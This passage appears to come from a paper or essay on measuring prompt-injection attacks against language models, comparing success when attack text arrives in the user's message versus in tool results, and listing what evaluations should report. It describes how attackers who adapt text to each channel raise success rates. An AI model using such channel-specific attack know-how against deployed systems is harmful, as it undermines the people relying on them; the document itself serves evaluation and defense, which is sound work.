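The text written for the user's message succeeds 35 percentage points less often in a tool result than in the user's message. For the text written for tool results, the drop is only 5 points. An attacker who adapts to each channel would succeed 40% of the time in the user's message and 25% in a tool result, a gap of 15 points. A paper that tested only the text written for the user's message would report that text's results correctly but understate the success rate attackers can reach in tool results by a factor of five. Gros and Gleave came close to testing each text in both channels when they searched for attacks separately in each layout, but their main results compare each layout's own attacks.

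### What a paper should report

Nguyen and colleagues ask for a stated definition of success, the limits on attempts, the judge's exact version and instructions, and a baseline that sends the plain request as many times as the attack. Chang and colleagues ask benchmark authors to list the kinds of attack they left out and any properties they couldn't determine. For results that depend on the channel, a paper would need to give:

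- the channel, the role label and the position of the attack, and who could write there in a real product
- the system prompt, the tools and any safeguards, or at least whether each was present
- successes and scored attempts for each channel, with the number of tries allowed per goal
- how the count treats errors, empty replies and runs in which the model never read the attack
- the judge's error rates, measured separately for each channel
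- whether the attack text was fixed, and if not, which channel the attacker developed it for and with how many attempts
- how often the model follows the same instruction when it comes from someone entitled to give it, and how often it refuses harmless requests.

Publishing the attacks themselves is harder, because other people could use them. MLCommons keeps its prompts secret but retains the evidence for authorised reviewers, who could check whether an attack written for chat makes sense in another channel.

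Reporting the number of sessions for each channel would take almost no effort, and it would let readers replace the paper's mix of attacks with their own. The main results table from the 2025 competition gives the success rates for direct and indirect attacks and their average, but not the number of sessions behind each rate, so readers have to calculate from those figures that indirect attacks made up one third of the total.
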